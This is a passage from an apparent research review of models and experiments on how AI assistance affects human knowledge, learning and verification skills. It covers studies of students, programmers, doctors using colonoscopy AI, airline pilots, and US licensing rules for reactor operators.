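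The best direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, where the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. This decline fits the theory, but programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis, which a count of public questions would miss. Even then, other programmers could no longer learn from that reasoning, so it would not add to the shared stock of knowledge.

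### Making AI less accurate on purpose

If welfare peaks at some level of AI accuracy, a regulator could try to keep accuracy at that level. Acemoglu and colleagues propose doing this by adding random noise to the AI's recommendations, which they call garbling, and work out the best policy when effort is highly elastic. The regulator first suppresses the recommendations completely until general knowledge has recovered past the tipping point, then allows them up to the best level of accuracy. The MIT Stone Center's summary describes both phases as generally necessary, but the paper says a society that still has enough general knowledge can skip the first. The policy can come too late, because suppressing the AI restores general knowledge only if it is still above the tipping point that would exist without any AI.

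The calculation ranks policies by average welfare over an infinite future, so a temporary loss of any size does not affect the ranking. Under this rule, even a tiny permanent gain would justify denying a whole generation accurate medical advice. A regulator who cared about the people alive during the moratorium could reach a different conclusion.

Kallel and El Louadi doubt that anyone could enforce the cap, because no developer wants to make its own product worse, accuracy has many dimensions, and countries would struggle to check one another's compliance. They think rules for single professions are more realistic. Robbins objects to the principle, noting that humans did not feed their young by "garbling the food supply to force children to forage".

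Both critics prefer to support the people who produce and check shared knowledge. Robbins would pay senior practitioners to audit AI output in their field and turn the errors they find into new standards. Fetzer, in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, argues that markets already reward private prediction far more than replication or public reasoning. He wants universities and public agencies to pay for verification. The model supports this approach over the cap, because better pooling of knowledge raises welfare at every level of accuracy, and a government can fund it without knowing where the threshold is.

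### How a better checker can weaken the people behind it

Individuals neglect general knowledge because it is a shared resource. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) show that skill can decline even when one organization owns it and bears the consequences of every mistake. They study verification capacity, people's ability to detect a given kind of error without the automated checker. Their example is a software team that reviews changes with the help of an automated analysis service. If the service goes down, or the software changes in a way the service wasn't built to analyse, the team has to find the errors alone.

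The team's ability to tell errors from good work depends on the total evidence it has:

$$d'^2 = 0.25 + K + C$$

The index $d'$ is a standard measure from signal detection theory, which studies how well people pick out a signal from noise. In the paper's illustration, 0.25 is people's ability to spot errors without special training, $K$ is their trained skill, and $C$ is the checker's contribution, which is zero when the checker is down. If the team wrongly flags 5% of good changes, it detects an error with probability $\Phi(d' - 1.645)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

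For a team with a skill of 2, one more unit of skill raises detection from 68% to 76% if the checker is weak ($C = 2.25$). If the checker is strong ($C = 16$), detection rises only from 99.6% to 99.7%, which hardly justifies the cost of training. But when the checker is down, the same unit raises detection from 44% to 56%. A better checker therefore makes skill less valuable while the checker is working, but no less valuable when it is down. Since the checker works on most days, the organization invests less in skill.

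In the illustration, skill decays by 15% per period, and the organization chooses how much practice and training to pay for. The checker is down a fifth of the time, usually in long stretches. The organization foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every error it misses. Gan and Gan compare three such organizations after a long period without interruptions.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
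|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organization with the best checker made a reasonable choice by its own standards. Over a long history that includes interruptions, it misses 8.8% of errors, while the organization with the weakest checker misses 15.0%. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the organization with the weakest checker. The best checker is still the better choice if errors are equally likely at any time. That no longer holds if errors cluster in the interruptions, which could happen if one software update both disables the checker and introduces bugs, or if an attacker waits for the checker to fail.

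Organizations that don't pay for all the harm they cause keep even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organization liable for only 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%. Full liability would correct that but would not change the 21.5% in the table, which already assumes it.

Gan and Gan chose these numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from a real organization. The colonoscopy and aviation studies they cite show weaker unaided performance after routine automation, but not that this mechanism caused it. The result also holds only if people and the checker are substitutes. Some tools instead make experts more useful by finding patterns that only an expert can interpret. A better tool of this kind could lead an organization to invest in more skill.

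### Keeping enough skill in reserve

An organization might promise to retrain people if its checker fails. Gan and Gan work out why this isn't enough. Suppose a waterworks needs a skill of 1 to catch dangerous errors without its checker, its people lose 10% of their skill per period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. The staff must cope with the period in which the checker fails and the next three. If they start with exactly 1, their skill falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, so they are below the requirement from the second period on. To still have 1 in the fourth period, they must start with

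$$\frac{1}{0.9^3} \approx 1.372$$

Before anything goes wrong, the waterworks must already have 37% more skill than the task requires. If training took eight periods, the waterworks would have to start with $1/0.9^7 \approx 2.09$ times the required skill. It could start with less if trainees were already due to qualify, if working without the checker kept people in practice, or if the interruption ended early.

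An organization could set itself a floor, such as detecting at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails, instead of minimizing its expected costs. Gan and Gan don't recommend this for everyone, because whether the extra skill is worth its cost depends on the floor's purpose and strictness. One advantage they see is that an organization can set a floor without estimating how often failures happen, which it can rarely learn from its own history. In the illustration, the 50% floor adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers, because those organizations already meet it, but adds about 15% with the best one. An organization can also compensate for missing skill by accepting more false alarms. If the one with the best checker accepted them on 20% of good work instead of 5%, it would detect 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 21.5%. It could also delay decisions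 or suspend the service, which is possible for a software release but not for a town's water supply over four training periods.

### Two broader models

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the worry about training to the whole economy. They argue that the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of verifying it, so firms will find it profitable to deploy AI whose work nobody has checked. Meanwhile, the supply of people who could check it shrinks because of what they call the missing junior loop. Expertise $S$ grows and decays according to

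$$\dot{S} = \delta\, T_e^{\gamma}\,(T_m + \sigma T_{sim})^{1-\gamma} - dS$$

where $T_e$ is time spent studying, $T_m$ is time spent on routine work, and $T_{sim}$ is time spent on simulated practice, which counts for less if the simulation is unrealistic (a low $\sigma$). The parameter $\gamma$ is the importance of theory, $\delta$ sets the overall speed of learning, and $d$ is the rate at which expertise fades. Because the equation multiplies study by practice, neither can fully replace the other. If both matter equally, cutting practice to a quarter halves the flow of new expertise, and cutting it to zero stops the flow however hard people study. Firms that give junior work to AI do exactly this. The remaining experts speed up the process through the "codifier's curse", since each correction they make becomes data for training their replacement. Catalini and colleagues propose liability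 for unverified AI, public funding for verification tools, and AI-generated simulations in which beginners can practise. This last remedy could work well for known problems, but Bainbridge's warning that nobody can simulate a fault nobody has thought of still applies. The equation itself is an assumption about how people learn, and the paper doesn't estimate its parameters.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a specific danger point. In their model, human capability $H$, on a scale from 0 to 1, grows with practice and fades as people delegate a larger share $D$ of their tasks:

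$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H + 0.01)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

In Park and colleagues' model, people delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate. In simulations, human capability stays above 0.80 while AI capability is below 0.80, but falls to 0.16 once AI capability reaches 0.90. The drop is steepest at about 0.85, or between 0.82 and 0.92 under other settings. Park and colleagues read this threshold off the simulated curves rather than deriving it from the equations, in which the skilled state becomes unstable only when AI capability reaches 1. The calibration is weak because, for each of four fields, they chose a forgetting rate to reproduce one observed decline, and one adjustable number can always fit one observation. For pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate on a test as a 38% loss of capability. They also fitted the model closely to mathematics scores from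 15 countries, but that fit can't establish that technology caused the decline and doesn't test the threshold. They accept that the threshold is a hypothesis. By their own measure, based on exam scores, GPT-4 had already passed it in March 2023. Doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more human capability than the baseline, but this raises it only from 0.159 to 0.305. Getting above 0.5, which they regard as resilient, requires doing 40% of tasks without AI.

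### What someone would have to measure

The models give different answers on premise 5 because they make different assumptions about how people relearn. In Gan and Gan's illustration, training costs the same however few skilled people are left, and even the least prepared organization recovers most of its ability within ten periods. Park and colleagues make learning depend on existing capability, so a society that has lost nearly all of it recovers extremely slowly. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a society below the tipping point can't recover while everyone keeps using the AI. Settling this would take evidence, rather than better mathematics, on how quickly beginners learn a skill when few people still have it and whether AI tutors can replace those people.

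The elasticity of effort is easier to study. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams or firms that adopt AI at different times, and tracking how much each contributes to shared documentation and public forums. Researchers would also have to track private channels, to find out whether people had stopped explaining their reasoning or were now explaining it only in private. They should also count the people who stop contributing, because Kallel and El Louadi expect those departures to do more damage than a general decline in effort. The theory would be seriously weakened if people used the time AI saved them to work on harder problems and shared what they found.

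To study verification capacity, Gan and Gan propose introducing a checking tool to teams in random order and regularly testing each team without it. Testers would plant known errors among work they had already verified, and count false alarms as well as misses, since a team that rejected everything would catch every error. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could show whether the intermediate organization met a 90% detection target, but detecting the skill it would lose in a single period would take a larger test. If teams kept their unaided skill despite practising less, or if a little training restored it, an organization could rely on a better checker without weakening its teams' own ability to check.

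## Experiments on learning and skill with AI assistance

Testing people after taking the AI away is also the simplest way to check premise 2, and researchers have done it with schoolchildren, students, programmers and office workers. In most of these experiments, researchers randomly assign who gets AI while learning, then give everyone the same test without it. The results bear mainly on whether people who rely on AI gain a skill in the first place, rather than on whether experts lose skills they already have.

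### Better practice and worse exams

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. According to PsyPost, the trial took place in about fifty ordinary classrooms at a large school in Turkey, over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Some students practised without AI, some used a standard chatbot that would give them the answer, and some used a tutor, built on the same model, that was instructed to help them work the problem out.

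Practice grades were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor. In the mathematics exam, which everyone took without AI, students who had practised with the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as the group without AI. Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that they did not do significantly better.

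A similar gap can appear within fifteen minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, people worked through twelve fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, either alone or with the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI already had the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. There was no penalty for a wrong answer, and Liu and colleagues take the skipping as a sign that people had become less willing to persist.

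That first comparison was unfair to the AI group. The researchers dropped people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI, since weak participants could pass by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, they screened everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank: the AI group scored 71% and the control group 77%, with no significant difference in skipping. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76% against 89% for the control group and skipped more questions.

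The control groups also had more practice, because they had worked through the earlier problems themselves and seen the solution whenever they made a mistake. So the simplest explanation is that people who copied answers missed a chance to learn, not that AI damaged a skill they already had. That is enough to support premise 2 if people miss every such chance.

### Understanding code that an AI wrote

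In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured understanding, including the ability to notice when something has gone wrong, more directly than an exam grade does. They asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to build two small features with Trio, a code library that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, mostly on finding errors, reading code and explaining concepts.

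The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, suggests that the engineers without AI scored higher because they made more mistakes and learned how the library fails by fixing them. Bainbridge made a similar point about plant operators.

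Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did.

| How the engineer used the AI | Engineers | Average quiz score | Average minutes on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix the errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write the code, then asked follow-up questions | 2 | 86% | 24 |
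| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The seven engineers who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI and finished slightly faster. But these groups are tiny, and the engineers chose how to use the AI, so their curiosity may explain their scores. The 17-point gap between the two main groups is more reliable because Shen and Tamkin assigned people to them at random. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) quotes the information scientist Kevin Crowston, who describes people in this position as "basically borrowing skills from the AI".

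### Essays and brain activity

The best-known study of AI and thinking is weaker evidence than either of these. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, in three sessions over four months. The Decoder reports that most participants were students at Boston-area universities, and that they had 20 minutes for each essay. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, meaning that signals from different parts of the brain were less closely coupled. Its members also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT still showed reduced connectivity when they wrote unaided, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as a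 "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on the paper, calculate that a design like this needs about 159 participants. They also find results that differ from page to page, and can't tell how the analysis corrected for up to 1,000 statistical tests. With that many tests, chance alone would produce about 50 "significant" results at the usual 5% level. Their most important objection is that weaker connectivity could reflect a different strategy or a shift of attention, as well as less effort. The people who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as those who used nothing, which doesn't fit well with the idea that every tool adds to the debt.

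Even a larger study of this kind would provide little evidence for or against premise 2. People who can't quote a sentence that ChatGPT wrote haven't forgotten anything, because they never composed it. The experiment didn't test whether the ChatGPT group became worse at building an argument, which is the skill that matters.

### People who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI can help students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI, and about two-thirds of those students used it. On a test immediately afterwards, which everyone took without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored about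 7 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56%. On an unannounced second test a week later, they were still 4 points ahead of a control average of 50%. They also wrote somewhat better essays on the day of the second test, again without AI.

Both results are uncertain. Students with AI access broke the rules of the first test more often, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the immediate gain roughly in half. Nobody cheated on the second test, but if AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time.

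The design also removed one of the main ways AI could harm learning, which is that students may not spend the time it saves on learning. Nearly everyone used the full 35 minutes, so students who spent less time writing spent more time reading and searching. In ordinary coursework they could have stopped early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the AI users who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam scores, while those who took as long as students without AI scored the same as them.

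The main workplace evidence is a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, which Tsipursky summarizes. When an AI suggested replies during customer conversations, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among newer and less skilled agents. When the system went down, agents who had been using it kept some of their improvement. Inexperienced agents had also started to communicate more like the best ones. An outage is a useful test because it removes the AI while people are still doing their real job. But the study covered one firm, outages are short, and a good reply to an angry customer is easier to imitate than a mathematical proof.

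Researchers at the University of Minnesota ran a trial with about 100 law students. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that those who used AI early in a legal task did better later, even after losing access to it. However, Midwest Frontier AI points out that the comparison group also had AI, as a final editor. The trial therefore provides evidence about when to use AI, but can't show whether students would have learned more without it.

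### What the pooled results show

Two analyses from 2026 combine many such studies and at first seem to disagree. Both report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. An effect of 0.2 would move an average student ahead of about 58% of the comparison group.

Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other randomized experiments that tested people without AI and found an average gain of 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, looked only at programming. Across ten studies with 1,069 learners, they found an average gain of 0.14, which could easily be due to chance. The effect was 0.76 when learners could use AI in the exam and −0.06 (interval −0.36 to 0.24) when they couldn't.

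That interval covers most of the range that Contractor and Reyes report, so both results are consistent with a small benefit. The pooled experiments also include tutors that researchers had designed or restricted to protect learning, and results from those tutors may not apply to the chatbots most people use. Only four of the ten programming studies were true experiments. The two analyses are evidence against the claim that using AI generally stops people learning, but they don't support treating good work done with AI as proof of learning.

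Long-term evidence is scarcer and less encouraging. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT was released, students spent much less time on the problems that AI could easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they remembered. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so other changes over those years could partly explain the results, but the data are closer to everyday behaviour than data from a laboratory session.

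### Answers, effort and feedback

The contrast between the chatbot and the tutor in Turkey suggests that the harm comes from receiving answers. Older research is consistent with this. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which prompting learners to explain their own reasoning produced moderate gains, and sometimes taught them more than being given an explanation did.

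Comparing people by how they chose to use AI is a less reliable way to test this. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. But people who had the AI and said they hadn't used it solved 89%, while the control group, who also worked without help, solved only 77%. That 12-point difference probably arose because more capable or determined people left the AI alone, and the same kind of difference could explain why those who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers.

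Experiments that steer people towards one kind of use avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six, which used methods such as withholding answers, making students take notes, or giving written advice. They show that design can protect learning, but not reliably. The methods raised later test scores in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, a specially designed tutor taught no more than ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice stopped some students from pasting in their questions but did not improve their exam results.

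Contractor and Reyes explain the pattern with a model in which AI acts as both tutor and writer. As a tutor, it helps students learn more from each minute of reading, which gives them a reason to read more. As a writer, it produces a good essay whatever the student knows, which removes one of the rewards for reading. Before AI, even students who cared only about grades had to learn something to get them. The model by Acemoglu and colleagues includes only the second effect, because its AI advice only replaces what people would have found out through their own effort. If AI also raised how much people learn from each unit of effort ($\lambda_I$ in the model), its effect on shared knowledge could be much less bleak.

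Experience also affects how much people gain, but not in a consistent direction. Among the support agents, beginners gained most, but Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. Feedback may explain the difference. A new support agent finds out within a minute whether a reply has calmed the customer. A junior patent lawyer may wait years to learn whether a claim was badly drafted, and can't yet see what is wrong with the AI's version, whereas a senior lawyer can compare it with what they would have written. Tsipursky also thinks feedback may explain why support agents learned and the Turkish students didn't, but no experiment has tested this directly.

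If learning depends on feedback, an apprentice at the waterworks could learn to set the phosphate dose by checking lead readings, but nobody could learn to judge aquifer plans from that kind of feedback.

### Misjudging what one can do alone

Using AI can keep people from noticing that they are losing a skill, so they may not act to protect it. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the Turkish students who used AI, including the high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned. Without AI, the weakest performers usually overrate themselves the most. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous conference submission, summarizes a 2026 study by Fernandes and colleagues in which everyone who used AI overrated their performance, whatever their ability, and those who knew most about AI were the most overconfident.

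Experienced professionals can misjudge both AI tools and their own performance. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, software developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they thought it had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Current tools are far better, so the slowdown is out of date. The developers' mistake is still relevant, because they had just done the work and couldn't tell whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

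By contrast, the Middlebury students who had been allowed AI estimated its effect on their test scores at 3 points, close to the actual 4, while those who hadn't used it expected it to add 25. Both groups underestimated their own scores. They made these estimates just after answering ten questions without help, which may have shown them how much they knew. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of. If so, regular unaided tests would be useful even when they teach nothing, because they would show people which skills they have lost.

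### Learning when nobody needs the skill

None of these experiments reproduces a world in which nobody needs the skill. Most lasted between fifteen minutes and a few months, and each tested one subject or task. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterward and don't know whether the effect would last until the next day. The AI models were older and weaker than those available in late 2026. A better model could be a better tutor, but it would leave people with fewer reasons to do the work themselves.

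In several of these experiments, participants had a reason to learn. The Turkish students had an exam coming, and Shen and Tamkin told their engineers to expect a quiz. At Middlebury, each correct answer earned a ticket in a cash lottery, and 61% of the students who used AI used it only to support their own work, while 9% used it only to do the work for them. Liu and colleagues paid people the same regardless of how many problems they solved, and 61% of those with AI said they mainly used it to get answers. The Middlebury and Liu experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of incentives, but the contrast is consistent with Contractor and Reyes's model, in which students who value knowledge less delegate more.

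*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar effect in an experiment with logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. In a town where AI does all the cognitive work, help would cost almost nothing and residents would face no exam afterwards. The results from Turkey and from Liu and colleagues are therefore a better guide to what most residents would do than the Middlebury results, which are more useful for judging what curious residents could achieve.

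The control groups are the hardest part of these experiments to apply to the town. They learned because a researcher or teacher had them work on a problem without AI. To test premise 2 fully, researchers would have to offer people an excellent free tutor and an AI that runs the waterworks, without exams or pay for learning, and check twenty years later who could run the plant.

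## Skill loss in professions that automated early

Nobody has run that twenty-year test, but doctors and pilots who were already experts have worked with automation long enough to show whether they lose skills they once had. Most of the evidence comes from observing them at work or testing them in simulators, which is closer to real life than a classroom trial but makes it harder to tell what caused a decline.

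### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The AI was then on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found one in 145 of 648 unaided examinations, or 22.4%, a fall of 6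 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

The fall in detection rates may reflect a change in the patients rather than in the doctors' skill. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, and the centres used the free capacity to take people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in that period, with and without AI, up from 795. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and alarm symptoms, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, fell by 12 percentage points, while the two with the lowest fell much less. That could happen if the highest starting rate was partly due to chance.

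Pooled trials suggest that AI raises the detection rate by about 8 points, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. The doctors may have become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, these patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the difference may be due to chance. If the doctors did get worse, a hospital that compared only its AI days with its other days would credit the AI with a gain of 3 points and not notice the doctors' decline.

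Even if the decline is real, it might not be a loss of skill, since three months is a short time to forget something learned over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when working without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. Looking less carefully is just as bad for the patient as losing skill, but it should be easier to correct.

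### Two studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in a Norwegian trial through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The trial measured how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For the six experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 26.7% with AI, then to 27.2% without it. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. The final rate was not significantly different from the first in either group.

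Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) doesn't fit this explanation well. A single Japanese centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and recorded results for three years. Although AI remained in use throughout, detection without it did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved.

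Neither study rules out a loss. Doctors can improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide some deskilling, and the less experienced Norwegians had about 17 months to improve between their first and last stages. For the experienced Norwegians, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the colonoscopy studies inconsistent, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. These results are a good reason to keep testing doctors without AI, but they are weak evidence that experts in general will decline within months.

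### What pilots forget

The evidence from aviation is stronger, because airline pilots have relied on automation for most of their careers. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours in the air. Only two ever practised with all the automatic flying aids off, but the group could still fly by hand. On the way in to the airport, for example, they strayed off course on 1 of 48 assigned legs.

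The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. Normally a computer keeps track of the route and another system warns of faulty instruments. Without these systems, the pilots had to work out where they were, what came next and which instrument was wrong.

| Task without the usual automation | Pilots who failed, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Fly to a radio beacon | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
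| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 |
| Hold altitude when one altimeter is faulty | 12 |
| Avoid a stall warning when all airspeed readings are false | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong with the instruments, but they had difficulty working out what it was. Five never checked the faulty altimeter against the other one in the cockpit. Premise 2 is about this kind of understanding. Casner and colleagues didn't test the same pilots before they came to rely on automation, so the table can't show how much ability they had lost. But all 16 said they had trained extensively in radio navigation, and none had practised it recently. Gan and Gan cite older research that also found that unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones.

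Pilots' minds seem to wander more when a computer navigates, which may limit how well supervising the automation preserves those skills. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Their minds were off the flight 20% of the time when the computer navigated and 5% when it didn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. They may have lost the habit of following the route, though people who are easily distracted might navigate badly anyway.

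Lenharo describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team looked at accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Hand-flying also suffers when pilots do too little of it. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots as they flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Recent practice predicted their accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights, did worse. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues) compared long-haul captains with short-haul first officers. The captains had over four times as many flying hours but had made only 3.4 landings in the previous month, against 16.6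 for the first officers. Seven of the 27 captains strayed outside the limits for a pilot's licence, compared with two of the 30 first officers. The captains were also twenty years older and flew a bigger aircraft, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of practice. The larger study is more convincing because it included captains and first officers from both kinds of route.

Pilots can't be relied on to notice their own skill loss. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots rated their basic instrument flying highly, then flew all five test manoeuvres below the standard for an airline licence.

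The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), estimated that automation was in use for 90% of flight time, but the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that it had no way to determine how often pilots flew by hand. In 2013 the FAA had encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but it never established whether the airlines had done so. Pilots now spend most of a flight monitoring, yet only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess it beyond listening to what pilots called out.

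According to the same audit, automation has made flying safer. This supports the case for delegation, since passengers may be safer with an out-of-practice pilot and a good autopilot than with a well-practised pilot and no autopilot. The lost skill matters when the automation fails or the crew misunderstands it, as the crew of an Asiana Airlines flight did before crashing short of the runway in San Francisco in 2013.

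### Making practice a legal duty

Reactor operators in the United States must practice regularly to keep the right to work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses* requires them to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, about a ninth of a full-time job. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under another operator's direction before returning. Operators also take a written examination and an annual operating test, and plants must offer extra training to those who do badly.

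The regulations list 27 exercises, from starting up the reactor to dealing with a broken steam line. Operators must do 12 every year, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power, and the rest every two years, where they apply to the plant. One exercise is a malfunction of an automatic control system. Operators can practise emergencies in a simulator if it behaves like their own plant and has a similar control layout.

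The rule for airline pilots is much cruder. Gan and Gan note that it requires at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. At 3.4 landings a month, the long-haul captains in the study by Haslbeck and colleagues would have made about three times the required number of landings, but a quarter of them still flew outside the limits. The rule also doesn't require pilots to navigate without the computer, the task that gave Casner's pilots the most trouble.

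The reactor rules are better because regulators could specify exactly what an operator must be able to do, and could test it. They could also make the owner pay, since a plant can't run without licensed operators. The FAA had less success with monitoring, which its inspectors didn't know how to test, and with hand-flying, which it only encouraged. It issued a binding training rule later in 2013 but gave airlines until 2019 to comply. At reactors, tests show every year who has fallen below the standard, and the plant has to do something about it, though this doesn't prove that operators would cope with a real emergency.

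When the real work is rare, people can practise in simulators instead. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers have to stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real in their careers. So an institution can maintain training for work that hardly ever happens. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. But a simulator can leave out the cases that matter. In Casner's study, pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the rest, possibly because they had rehearsed only a few familiar failures.

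### If no human did the job

The reactor rules are written for reactors run by humans. Under the definition published by FindLaw, an active operator must hold a post on the shift crew and be responsible for its duties. A licence also ends when the operator leaves the plant's employment, and the regulator renews it only if the operator is still needed. If AI ran the plant, the people in reserve would therefore lose their licences under the present rules. The owner would also have no need for them, so a new law would have to require it to keep them.

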